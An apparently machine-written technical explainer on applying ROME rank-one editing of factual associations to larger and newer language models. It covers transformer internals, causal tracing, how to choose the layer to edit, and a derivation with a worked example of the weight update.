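# Scaling rank-one editing of factual associations (ROME and its successors) to larger language models

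## What a rank-one edit is, and what grows with the model

Rank-one model editing (ROME) changes one fact in a trained language model by rewriting some of its weights, the numbers set during training. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the technique and tested it on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, and GPT-J, which has 6 billion. In the paper's running example, the edit changes the model's answer for the Space Needle's location from Seattle to Paris. The model should give the new answer however the question is worded, and its answers about other landmarks should not change.

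The models that people now want to edit are often at least ten times the size of GPT-J. Many also have a different internal layout and have been trained further to answer requests in a chat. Some of Meng and colleagues' findings don't depend on these differences, but others may. Working out which ones do requires some knowledge of what happens inside a transformer, the type of network that all these models use.

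### From prompt to prediction

Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model first splits it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each, a list of a thousand or more numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the vectors to compute an output and adds it to them, so a token's vector at any point is its original vector plus the outputs of every layer so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and later layers can use what earlier layers have added.

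A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens: at the position of "downtown" it can bring in something from the position of "Needle", though never from a token further on, because GPT-type models work from left to right. The feed-forward part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately. If h is the vector at one position, a what attention adds there and m what the MLP adds, then

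new h = old h + a + m

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token, "downtown", into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and "Seattle" gets the highest.

The prompt does not contain the word Seattle, so the weights must supply it. To find where, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, in which they corrupted the subject's name and then restored single internal states to see which ones brought back the right answer. Middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token, here "Needle", mattered most. They propose that these MLPs respond to the name by adding properties of the Space Needle to the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers then copies the information to the prompt's last token.

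In GPT-2 and its near relatives the MLP consists of two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function σ between them:

m = W_down σ(W_up x)

Here x is the incoming vector after normalization. W_up maps x to a wider vector, typically with four times as many dimensions, and W_down, the down-projection, maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. Meng and colleagues call these matrices W_fc and W_proj. ROME edits only the down-projection of one layer.

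### The down-projection as a memory

The idea that an MLP works as a memory is older than ROME. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits it to Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced the transformer in 2017. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) studied what that memory contains. MLPs hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights, and Geva and colleagues interpreted each MLP's two matrices as a lookup table. Each row of the first matrix is a key that responds to some pattern in the text. The second matrix holds a matching value for each key, and the layer adds that value to its output in proportion to the key's response.

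They took a 16-layer model, sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys, and retrieved the 25 pieces of training text that triggered each key most strongly. Graduate students found at least one recognizable pattern for every key. One key responded to text ending in "substitutes" and another to text about television shows. Keys in lower layers tended to respond to wording, and those in upper layers to topic. The values were harder to interpret. Even in the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word matched the word that followed its key's top example in only about 3.5% of cases. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but it leaves most values unexplained. A typical input also activated hundreds of keys at once, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked word differed from that of every individual value. These results make it unlikely that a fact is stored in a single row.

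Meng and colleagues kept the idea that the layer is a memory but dropped the idea that its entries are individual rows. They treat the down-projection as a linear associative memory, a notion from the early 1970s. A key is the whole vector that enters the down-projection, and a value is the whole vector that it returns. The matrix W stores many such pairs at once, with Wk ≈ v for each, by minimizing the total squared error. "Key" and "value" therefore mean different things in the two papers, and neither meaning is related to the keys and values of attention. Editing papers follow Meng and colleagues, and *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) repeats their hypothesis nearly unchanged.

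Gradient descent gives some independent reason to think of a matrix in this way. For each training example, it changes a linear layer by the product of a column vector (the error at the output) and a row vector (the input). A trained matrix is therefore its starting value plus a very long sum of such products, and *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* uses this to express any linear layer as a key-value system over its training data. This does not imply that a single fact, such as the Space Needle's location, is stored in only a few of the terms.

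The whole-vector view did better in a direct comparison of editing methods on GPT-2 XL. Before editing, the false new answer was more probable than the true one in 22.2% of test cases. Knowledge Neurons, which picks out individual neurons and alters their rows, raised this to 28.7%, while ROME raised it to nearly 100%. But Knowledge Neurons is just one implementation of the per-neuron idea, so its failure is only weak evidence against that idea.

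Editing papers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, (s, r, o), for example (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object, here with Paris. ROME first runs the model on the subject's name with various short texts in front of it, and averages the vectors that enter the MLP's down-projection at the last subject token to get a key. It then searches for a value vector that would make the model answer "Paris" if the MLP produced it at that position. Finally, it changes the down-projection matrix so that the key retrieves the new value exactly, while the values retrieved by other stored keys change as little as possible.

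The change that achieves this has rank one, so it is the product of one column vector and one row vector. For any key k entering the edited layer, the edit adds the column to the output, scaled by the dot product of the row with k. A key at right angles to the row produces no change, and a key that partly lines up with it gets a little of Paris mixed into its output. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the down-projection is a matrix of 4,096 by 14,336, or about 59 million weights. An edit can alter all of them, but the 18,432 numbers in its column and row describe it completely.

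Because the key comes from the subject, the association is stored in only one direction. A model edited to say that the Space Needle is in Paris may still name the Space Needle when asked for the iconic landmark in Seattle. Meng and colleagues count the reverse as a separate association, which needs its own edit.

### Two reasons to edit

Meng and colleagues built ROME to test an idea about how models store facts. Causal tracing had suggested that a model recalls facts in its middle-layer MLPs while it processes the last token of the subject. They conjectured that any one of these MLPs could store any fact equally well. If so, writing one new pair into one layer should be enough to produce a fact that holds when the prompt is reworded and does not affect other subjects. In their limitations section, they describe ROME as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge, "not intended as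 a practical method for large-scale model training".

Other people have still wanted to use the method in practice, because a model's knowledge goes out of date and some of it was wrong to begin with. They need not care whether the storage hypothesis is true, so long as the edit works. But they also need the new fact to hold up in a long answer to a real user and the rest of the model to keep working afterwards, which the experiment did not require. Meng and colleagues warn that a model with a successfully changed fact will go on to generate further claims that are plausible but have no basis.

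The two aims call for different evidence about large models. Meng and colleagues ran causal traces on GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, and found much the same pattern as in GPT-2 XL. That supports the hypothesis at a larger size. But their main editing scores come from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and the similar trace in GPT-NeoX is only indirect evidence that an edit there would succeed.

### What changes in a larger model

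Size is only one of the differences between the models of 2022 and those that followed.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | MLP in each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 48 | one, ungated |
| GPT-J | 6B | 28 | one, ungated |
| GPT-NeoX | 20B | 44 | one, ungated |
| Llama 3 8B | 8B | 32 | one, gated, width 14,336 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70B | 80 | one, gated, width 28,672 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47B (13B active per token) | 32 | 8 gated experts of width 14,336, 2 active |
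| Qwen3-32B | 32B | 64 | one, gated |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30B (3B active) | 48 | 128 gated experts of width 768, 8 active |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235B (22B active) | 94 | 128 gated experts, 8 active |

Depth does not rise steadily with size. GPT-2 XL has more layers than GPT-NeoX, which is thirteen times larger, so a layer number that works in one model is a poor guide to the right layer in another. Much of the growth goes into width. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its open models, gives the 70-billion version a residual stream and an MLP twice as wide as those of the 8-billion version. This makes keys twice as long and gives the down-projection four times as many weights. The key covariance, a table ROME uses to protect existing memories, also has four times as many entries, because it has one row and one column for every coordinate of a key.

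The order of operations within a layer can vary too. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that, like GPT-J, computes attention and MLP in parallel from the same residual stream, so the key in such a layer contains nothing from that layer's own attention. Meng and colleagues state that their method applies to both arrangements, and results on GPT-J support this.

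Llama, Mixtral and Qwen3 use gated MLPs, for which *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) gives the usual formula:

m = W_down [SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x]

SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A gated MLP computes the key with two matrices instead of one, but it still has a single down-projection that takes a single vector as input, so the idea of a rank-one edit applies unchanged. Experiments are needed to tell whether the keys of a gated MLP separate subjects as cleanly as those of the older kind.

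Attention has also changed. In grouped-query attention, which Llama 3 and Qwen3 both use, several attention heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. *Coordinated Mixed-Precision KV Cache Quantization for Efficient LLM-based Multi-agent Systems* (2026) reports that three of every four layers in the newer Qwen3.8-27B replace standard attention with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent mechanism. ROME does not edit the attention weights, but attention shapes the vectors that reach the MLP and has to carry the recalled fact to the end of the prompt. These changes alone could therefore alter findings about where recall happens.

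Mixture-of-experts models differ most from the original setting because they have no single down-projection per layer to edit. *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) describes how a small router scores many parallel MLPs, called experts, and the layer returns a weighted sum of the outputs of the few that score highest. Every expert has its own down-projection, so Mixtral has 256 of them across its 32 layers and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144. An editor also can't simply choose an expert by the topic of a fact. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, checked three layers of their model and saw no obvious link between the topic of a text and the experts that processed it. Designs also differ in whether any expert is always on. The Qwen3 models have none, whereas Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, as described in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language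 Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), routes each token to 8 of 256 experts and also sends every token through one shared expert.

Some models also undergo instruction tuning, further training that teaches them to follow requests. Llama 3.1 and Mixtral come both with and without it. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes models that can also switch between answering immediately and writing out their reasoning first. ROME's prompts are unfinished sentences whose next word is the object of the fact, but a chat model receives a question inside a fixed template and may write a paragraph before giving the object.

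Finally, large models do not fit on one processor. At two bytes per weight, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, and the H100 processors Meta used to train its 405-billion-parameter Llama hold 80 gigabytes each. Engineers divide a model in two main ways, which they often combine. Pipeline parallelism gives each device some of the layers, so the matrix that ROME edits stays in one piece. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across devices, so an editor must split the update the same way.

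### Larger models and more edits

"Scaling" in this literature can mean making more edits or editing larger models, and titles do not always make clear which one applies. Meng and colleagues use "scalable" in the first sense, and their follow-up method, MEMIT, writes many facts at once. The "large-scale" editing in the title of *HoReN* (2026) likewise refers to long sequences of edits. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, uses "scalability" for the move from GPT-2 XL to Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Success in one sense implies little about success in the other. A method might write thousands of facts into GPT-J but fail on a mixture-of-experts model, or it might edit one fact successfully in a 70-billion-parameter model but ruin the model by the five-hundredth edit.

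In either sense, the work requires access to the model's weights. An editor has to record internal vectors, run gradients back through the network to find the new value, and overwrite a matrix, none of which is possible through a commercial service that returns only text. Public research on ROME has therefore used open-weight models, which anyone can download. When Black and colleagues released GPT-NeoX in 2022, it was, to their knowledge, the largest dense model of its type with public weights. Most larger models were available only through company interfaces or closed to outsiders. Since then, open-weight models have reached 405 billion parameters with Llama 3.1 (*Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment*, 2026) and 235 billion with Qwen3.

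Hardware still limits many researchers. *CounterMoral* used GPT-2 XL for its main experiments partly because of the memory limit of a 40-gigabyte processor, and ROME was the only method it ran on the Llama model. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) examined layer by layer how rewording shifts ROME's keys in GPT-J, the larger of the two models that Meng and colleagues had edited four years earlier.

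## Choosing the layer to edit

Anyone using ROME must first choose which layer to edit. Meng and colleagues chose layer 18 of the 48 in GPT-2 XL, counting from 0, based on their causal traces. The choice of layer also mattered in later experiments, but the results give reason to doubt that tracing is the best way to choose.

### Tracing a fact through the network

Causal tracing runs the model three times on the same prompt, for example "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the experimenter saves the residual-stream vector at each token after each layer. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of embeddings in ordinary text, which is enough to hide most of the information about which landmark the prompt names. The restoration run repeats the corrupted run, but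 the experimenter replaces the corrupted vector at a single token and layer with the clean one and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that vector carried much of the information needed to predict it.

Two differences in the probability P of the right answer summarize the outcome:

total effect = P(clean run) − P(corrupted run)

indirect effect of a state = P(restoration run) − P(corrupted run)

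The total effect measures how much the noise cost, and the indirect effect measures how much of that loss one state makes good.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, with ten samples of noise for each. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, a drop (the "total effect") that they report as 18.6 percentage points. States in the last layers at the prompt's last token had large indirect effects, which was inevitable because the model computes its prediction from them. The new finding was that states in earlier layers, at the subject's last token, also had large indirect effects. Restoring only the state after layer 15 at that token recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the loss.

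A residual-stream state sums the contributions of all earlier layers, so this result alone does not show whether the effect comes from MLPs or attention. Meng and colleagues therefore restored MLP and attention outputs separately, using ten neighbouring layers at a time because restoring a single layer had almost no effect. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention had the larger effect at the prompt's last token.

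Restoring an early state might recover the answer because the state already contains the fact, or because it identifies the Space Needle well enough for MLPs in later layers to supply the fact. To tell which, Meng and colleagues restored a state as before but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their values from the corrupted run, so the restored state could not change them. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, which means it had depended on the MLPs above them. States in higher layers kept most of theirs, so the information was already in the residual stream by then. Freezing attention instead produced no such transition. The transition occurs at around layer 18, which is also near the centre of the MLP effect, and Meng and colleagues give both facts as their reasons for editing there.

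These are averages, and the decisive token varies between facts. It is "Windows" in "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric". The best layer varies too. At the subject's last token, restoring the state at the best layer for each prompt recovers about 11 points on average, compared with 8.7 when using layer 15 for every prompt.

### Editing at every layer and token

A trace changes activations during one run, whereas an edit changes weights permanently. To relate the two, Meng and colleagues applied ROME to GPT-2 XL at each combination of layer and token and scored the edited models. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, where generalization and specificity both peaked in the middle layers, with generalization highest at layer 18. Edits at earlier or later tokens generalized poorly, affected other subjects, or both.

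The agreement between trace and sweep is good evidence for the choice of token but weaker evidence for the choice of layer. It is weaker for the layer because it compares two average curves from one model, and many quantities rise and fall once over the depth of a network.

Another difficulty is that the best layer to edit depends at least partly on the editing method. As baselines for ROME, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the same kind of matrix by ordinary gradient descent, one layer at a time, and searched for the best layer on 50 facts. In GPT-2 XL the best was layer 1, or layer 0 when they capped the size of the weight changes. In GPT-J it was layer 21, or layer 0 with the cap. A causal trace is the same whatever editing method follows it, so it cannot be used to choose both layer 18 for ROME and layer 1 for fine-tuning.

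### Predicting edits fact by fact

If a trace shows where a model keeps a fact, edits to that fact should work best where its trace is strongest. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction on individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They used 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, drawn from CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' collection of false statements for testing edits. For each fact, they traced the MLPs by restoring five layers at a time, and measured the effect at each layer as the fraction of the lost probability recovered. They then edited the fact with ROME at each of nine layers in turn. They measured success by the rewrite score, which is the rise in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise.

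Many facts had their strongest trace in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, well away from the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit in GPT-J, but edits to these facts still worked. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between trace and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. In regressions that Hase and colleagues fitted to the scores from all layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance, the trace alone 1.6%, and the two together 94.8%.

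Most of the 94.7% of variance that layer choice explains probably comes from the last layer, the only one tested where ROME's average score did not exceed 96%. An edit there is almost bound to fail, because it changes the state at the subject's last token and no later attention layer can carry the change to the end of the prompt. At the other layers, scores are so close to the maximum that there is little variance left for any predictor to explain. Scores on paraphrased prompts are further from the maximum, but the trace is still a poor guide to them. It adds 2.4 percentage points to the 27.9% of variance that the layer explains. When Hase and colleagues averaged the scores for rewriting, paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, stronger traces were associated with slightly worse edits at most layers.

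Perhaps inserting a false fact is simply the wrong task for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues tried four others, using prompts such as "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in":

- Tracing Reversal trains the model to give the answer that it gave when noise hid the subject.
- Fact Erasure lowers the probability of "Spain".
- Fact Amplification raises the probability of "Spain".
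- Fact Forcing raises the probability of "Spain" while noise hides the subject, which copies the conditions of the trace.

They ran all five tasks with ROME, MEMIT and two forms of constrained fine-tuning. Tracing results never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the variance explained by the edit layer. That maximum came from using fine-tuning for Fact Forcing, the task most similar to tracing and the least useful in practice. The result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, when they traced only the subject's last token, and when they set states to zero instead of restoring them. It held even for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, where one would most expect tracing to identify the right layer to edit.

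ROME, however, edits every fact at the same layer, which Meng and colleagues picked by averaging their traces. It therefore doesn't depend on predicting the best layer for each fact, and an average can be informative even when the individual traces are noisy. Hase and colleagues' main regression already accounts for average differences between layers, so it mostly tests whether a particular fact's trace can improve on a fixed layer, and at least in these models it cannot. Whether the average trace picks a good fixed layer is a separate question, and there is now some direct evidence on it.

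Editing a fact at one layer can also work well even if the model stores that fact elsewhere. Later attention reads only the running sum in the residual stream, so a new value written at layer 6 can outweigh what other layers contribute about the Space Needle's location. Hase and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." It fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable for storage. But Hase and colleagues also note that swapping layers in a transformer usually damages it badly, so it ought to matter where information enters. They leave the question open.

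Edits also succeed at layers where the causal trace is weak, so a successful edit is limited evidence that the trace shows where a model stores a fact. This matters less to someone who only wants a working edit. Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with drawing attention to the subject's last token, although they did not test the choice of token for each fact.

### How the settings change a trace

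A trace also requires strong enough noise. When Meng and colleagues reduced the noise to one standard deviation of the embeddings, the total effect became so small that they could hardly distinguish the indirect effects. When they also added noise to the token after the subject, the pattern stayed largely the same.

Replacing noise with a different kind of corruption matters much more. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (activation patching is a more general name for causal tracing), Zhang and Nanda (2023) swapped the subject for a similar one with the same number of tokens, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. On 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise gave the familiar MLP peak near layer 16. The peak was barely visible with swapped subjects, and was two to five times higher with noise across the window sizes they tried.

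Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise gives the network inputs unlike any in its training and so disrupts mechanisms unrelated to the fact. Their evidence comes from a different task in the smallest GPT-2, completing a sentence with one of two names. One attention head that helps with the task appeared to hurt it under noise but not under swapping. They call this evidence tentative and do not claim that traces made with noise are wrong. Part of the peak under noise may also reflect the recovery of general information, such as that the subject is a building, because noise removes nearly everything about the subject. Swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum removes only what distinguishes them, and both are famous European landmarks.

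Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping the subject and measuring the effect as the difference between the model's raw scores for "Paris" and "Rome", the answer for the swapped-in subject. They prefer this to the probability of "Paris", which can miss components that push against the right answer. Hase and colleagues used noise and zeroing, so their negative result does not cover traces made this way.

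The result also depends on the window, the number of layers restored together. Larger windows recover more of the answer, and Zhang and Nanda found that they make the peak look sharper than the sum of single-layer effects does. Window size also affects where the peak falls. In Hase and colleagues' numbering, which starts at 1, a window of ten centred on layer 5 of GPT-J restores layers 1 to 10, but one centred on layer 1 restores only layers 1 to 5, so layer 5 has an advantage simply because more layers are restored. As Hase and colleagues narrowed the window, the peaks for many facts moved from layer 5 towards layer 1 and from layer 24 towards layer 28.

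The output of a single layer has almost no effect, while the outputs of ten layers together have a considerable effect, which suggests that components act jointly. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that in the smallest GPT-2, changing two attention heads or two MLP layers at once could have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of the two separate effects. So the strongest individual components may not make up the strongest set, and there are far too many possible sets to try them all.

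Yan and colleagues search for a good set by gradient descent. Every component i gets a setting m_i between 0, which leaves its state alone, and 1, which replaces the state with one from a corrupted run. (This reverses Meng and colleagues' procedure, which puts clean states into a corrupted run.) With ℓ as the effect on the output, the search minimizes

1/(1 + ℓ) + λ₁ Σ m_i + λ₂ Σ m_i(1 − m_i)

The λ₁ term favours small sets and the λ₂ term pushes each setting towards 0 or 1. Both weights grow during the search, which stops once few enough settings exceed 0.5. On GPT-2 XL, sets of attention heads found this way had a somewhat larger effect on gender bias than sets of the individually strongest heads (0.212 against 0.188 when each set contained 40% of all heads). The advantage was larger for MLP neurons, including on CounterFact prompts in a small distilled GPT-2.

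The largest model Yan and colleagues traced, LLaMA-13B, was tested on binding variables in equations, not on factual recall. Joint tracing is more useful for methods such as MEMIT, which spread a change over several layers, than for ROME. However, Yan and colleagues' main experiments measure changes to internal states, not weight edits, and Hase and colleagues' result is a reason not to assume that one predicts the other.

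### Testing layers directly

Instead of predicting where an edit will work, one can try it at every layer, as Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) did for GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*. They used five datasets and R-ROME, a variant of ROME that computes its keys more consistently. They found the layer where the edit worked best for each fact, and the single layer with the best average for each dataset. They call that single layer golden if using it for every fact works about as well as choosing a layer for each fact separately.

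In most cases, editing one fixed layer worked nearly as well as editing the best layer for each fact. On ZsRE, a set of factual questions, the best fixed layer of GPT-2 XL reproduced 99.9% of the new answer's tokens, against 100% for the best layer per fact. The difference was statistically significant in nine of the fifteen combinations of model and dataset, but usually small. WikiBio was the main exception, where the fixed layer scored 82.6% against 89.0% in GPT-2 XL and 85.4% against 93.0% in Gemma3-12B. No method of choosing a layer for each fact could beat the per-fact figures, since they already take the best result from all layers. The failure of individual traces therefore matters less for editing than it might seem.

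The layer chosen from the average trace scored 68.9% on WikiBio in GPT-2 XL and 68.2% in Gemma3-12B, far below the fixed layers just mentioned. Datta and colleagues report that it still beat a random layer, so the average trace contains some useful information.

To avoid choosing a layer using the test facts, Datta and colleagues repeated the sweep on about 10% of each dataset and tested the chosen layer on the rest. The sample was only about 100 facts for ZsRE and 30 for WikiBio. The chosen layer often differed from the true best but usually scored within about a point of it. The largest loss in rewriting score was on ZsRE in Gemma3-12B, where they chose layer 27 (93.3%) instead of layer 18 (97.6%).

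Datta and colleagues conclude that the golden layers depend on the model and very little on the data. Their detailed results support this conclusion less well for measures other than success on the edit prompt. The table gives the layer with the best test score on each measure. Portability means success on questions whose answers follow from the new fact.

| Model | Dataset | Edit prompt | Paraphrases | Other facts unchanged | Portability |
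|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ZsRE | 19 | 17 | 47 | 29 |
| GPT-2 XL | CounterFact | 18 | 18 | 47 | 15 |
| LLaMA2-7B | ZsRE | 10 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| LLaMA2-7B | CounterFact | 4 | 15 | 2 | 3 |
| Gemma3-12B | ZsRE | 18 | 40 | 11 | 22 |
| Gemma3-12B | CounterFact | 35 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Some of these layers were best by only tiny margins. On CounterFact in LLaMA2-7B, layer 2 came within 0.3 points of layer 4 on the edit prompt. Others reflect a real conflict between metrics. An edit at layer 47, the last in GPT-2 XL, leaves other facts alone because it has hardly any effect. The best layers for the edit prompt and for paraphrases are close together in GPT-2 XL, near Meng and colleagues' layer 18, but they are 22 layers apart on ZsRE in Gemma3-12B, so they may not agree in a newer model.

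Datta and colleagues also propose a shortcut, Layer Gradient Analysis (LGA), which ranks layers without making any edits. For each fact in the sample, it computes two gradients with respect to a layer's MLP weights, one for the model's loss on the query followed by the old answer and one for the query followed by the new answer. A layer's score is the dot product of the two, summed over the facts:

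score(L) = Σ g_L(old) · g_L(new)

LGA discards layers with outlying totals, then picks the remaining layer with the highest score. A layer scores well if its weights strongly affect both answers and the two gradients point in similar directions.

The justification is that, to a first approximation, the smallest weight change that lowers the loss on the new answer by a given amount δ has length δ/‖g(new)‖. The dot product cannot exceed the product of the two gradients' lengths, so this change is no longer than δG/score, where G is the length of the largest old-answer gradient in any layer. A high score therefore guarantees that a small change is enough, and small changes should disturb the model less. But by the same reasoning, the length of the new-answer gradient alone should be a better criterion, because it gives the size of the smallest change exactly, while the score gives only an upper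 limit. Datta and colleagues tried that criterion and it performed worse, so the support for LGA comes more from its results than from the derivation.

Those results are moderately good. Across three rank-one editing methods in GPT-2 XL, LGA improved the overall score by an average of 1.9% over tracing. The gains were larger in Gemma3-12B, reaching 19.2% for success on the edit prompt in WikiBio. In LLaMA2-7B, LGA did better than tracing on three datasets and about as well on a fourth. On ZsRE, LGA raised the overall score across the three models by 8.7% compared with the average of three random layers. In LLaMA2-7B, however, edits at the random layers already reproduced 95.8% of the new answers' tokens, compared with 96.3% at LGA's layer.

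The sweep on a small sample is a harder standard, and the published figures allow the comparison for success on the edit prompt.

| Model and dataset | Layer from LGA | Layer from sweep on about 10% of facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ZsRE | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| GPT-2 XL, WikiBio | 74.8% | 82.6% |
| GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | 95.9% | 98.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B, ZsRE | 96.3% | 96.5% |
| Gemma3-12B, ZsRE | 95.4% | 93.3% |

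LGA did better than the sweep only once, in the same case where the small sample had made the sweep's result misleading. But it ran roughly 30 to 60 times faster than the sweep on GPT-2 XL, so it is more useful for narrowing down the candidate layers than for making the final choice.

### A procedure for an unfamiliar model

None of these experiments tested where to edit in models larger than 12 billion parameters, so anyone editing a larger model has no published layer number to rely on. The evidence favours the following procedure.

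1. Collect a hundred or more facts that the model already completes correctly, in the kind of prompt that the edits will have to serve. Put aside a separate set for the final check.
2. Aim the edit at the last token of the subject. Tracing and ROME's sweep both support this choice, though a few names with a decisive earlier word will be exceptions.
3. Try the intended editing method on a coarse grid of layers, perhaps every fourth one, and restore the original weights after each edit. Leave out the last layer. If the model is too large for this, use LGA or an average trace to suggest candidates, but include some layers that neither suggests. Tracing may not save any time, as Hase and colleagues needed about twelve hours to trace their facts and eight to edit them at eight layers.
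4. Score paraphrases and neighbouring subjects as well as the edit prompt. Success on the edit prompt is often near its ceiling over much of the network and so does little to separate the candidates.
5. Test the layers around the best candidates. Where several neighbours score about equally, take one from the middle of the group, because a single high score in a small sample may be luck.
6. Confirm the choice on the facts put aside, and repeat the search after any change of editing method. Check the numbering too, since a layer 6 that counts from 1 is layer 5 in code that counts from 0.

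## Computing the edit and writing it into the weights

After choosing a layer and a token, an editor must compute the key, find the value and write the pair into the weights. The writing step has an exact solution, and deriving it first shows what the key and value are for.

### Deriving the update

Let W be the down-projection before the edit, k* the subject's key and v* the new value. The layer already stores many other pairs. Their keys form the columns of a matrix K, and their values form the columns of V. Meng and colleagues look for the matrix W' that

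minimizes ‖W'K − V‖² subject to W'k* = v*

The constraint stores the new pair, and the minimization protects the old ones.

They assume that W already fits the old pairs as well as any matrix could. At the best fit the derivative of the squared error is zero, which means that

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

To bring in the constraint, they use a Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for minimizing one quantity while holding another fixed. The constraint has one equation for each coordinate of v*, so the multiplier is a vector Λ of the same length:

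L = ½‖W'K − V‖² − Λᵀ(W'k* − v*)

Setting the derivative with respect to W' to zero gives

W'KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ

Subtracting the earlier equation removes V. With C = KKᵀ, this leaves

(W' − W)C = Λk*ᵀ

C is symmetric, and if it has an inverse, multiplying both sides by that inverse on the right gives the update:

W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Meng and colleagues did not have to impose a rank of one, because a single new pair leads to it automatically. Substituting the update into W'k* = v* gives the column:

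Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The numerator is the difference between the new value and the layer's current output. The denominator is a single number, which some edits make almost zero.

C is the key covariance. Its diagonal entries are large for coordinates where stored keys tend to have large values. The keys that a model stored in training are unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from the keys that ordinary text produces. V cancels, so they don't need it. The overall scale of C cancels too, because C⁻¹ appears once in the row and once in the denominator, so an average over sampled keys works as well as a sum.

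The formula also gives the side effect on any other key k:

change in output = (v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The fraction equals 1 for the subject's own key. For any other key, it is the share of the edit that is unintentionally added to that key's output.

The assumption that W is the best fit is doubtful, since gradient descent trained the matrix to help predict text, not to fit a list of pairs. The formula does not depend on this assumption, however. If the aim is to keep the layer's present outputs, V becomes WK, the equation for the best fit holds automatically, and the rest of the derivation is unchanged. A more serious limitation is that the formula limits changes to the output of one layer, whereas users care about the model's final predictions. It counts all errors of the same size equally, even if later layers amplify some of them.

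### A worked example

Suppose a layer has two-dimensional keys and values, and W is the identity matrix, so each key's value is the key itself. If ordinary text has produced the key (1, 0) four times and the key (0, 1) once, then C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. The subject's key is k* = (1, 1) and the new value is v* = (1, 3).

The layer now returns (1, 1) for this key, so the gap is (0, 2). The row is C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1), and its dot product with k* is 1.25. Therefore

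Λ = (0, 2) / 1.25 = (0, 1.6)

W' = [[1, 0], [0.4, 2.6]]

The edited matrix returns (1, 3) for the subject's key, as required. For the common key (1, 0) it returns (1, 0.4) instead of (1, 0), a disturbance of 0.4. For the rare key (0, 1) it returns (0, 2.6) instead of (0, 1), a disturbance of 1.6.

With the identity matrix in place of C, the edit would disturb both keys by 1.0. Using C reduces the disturbance to the common key by 60% but increases it for the rare key by 60%. Overall, the squared disturbance summed over all five occurrences falls from 5.0 to 3.2. However, ROME's side effects are then larger for inputs that are unusual in the text used to compute C, so a check on ordinary prose could miss damage to an obscure subject.

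### Finding the key

A subject's key varies with the text before it, so ROME averages the key over random prefixes. Meng and colleagues generate these prefixes with the model itself. Their main text describes 50 prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, but their implementation notes describe 20, half with 5 tokens and half with 10.

Using prefixes improves the edit, but their exact number does not seem to matter much. In GPT-2 XL, the combined score for efficacy, generalization and specificity was 89.2 with the 20 prefixes and 86.1 with none. Adding ten prefixes of length 50 gave 89.3, and using 60 short ones gave 89.2.

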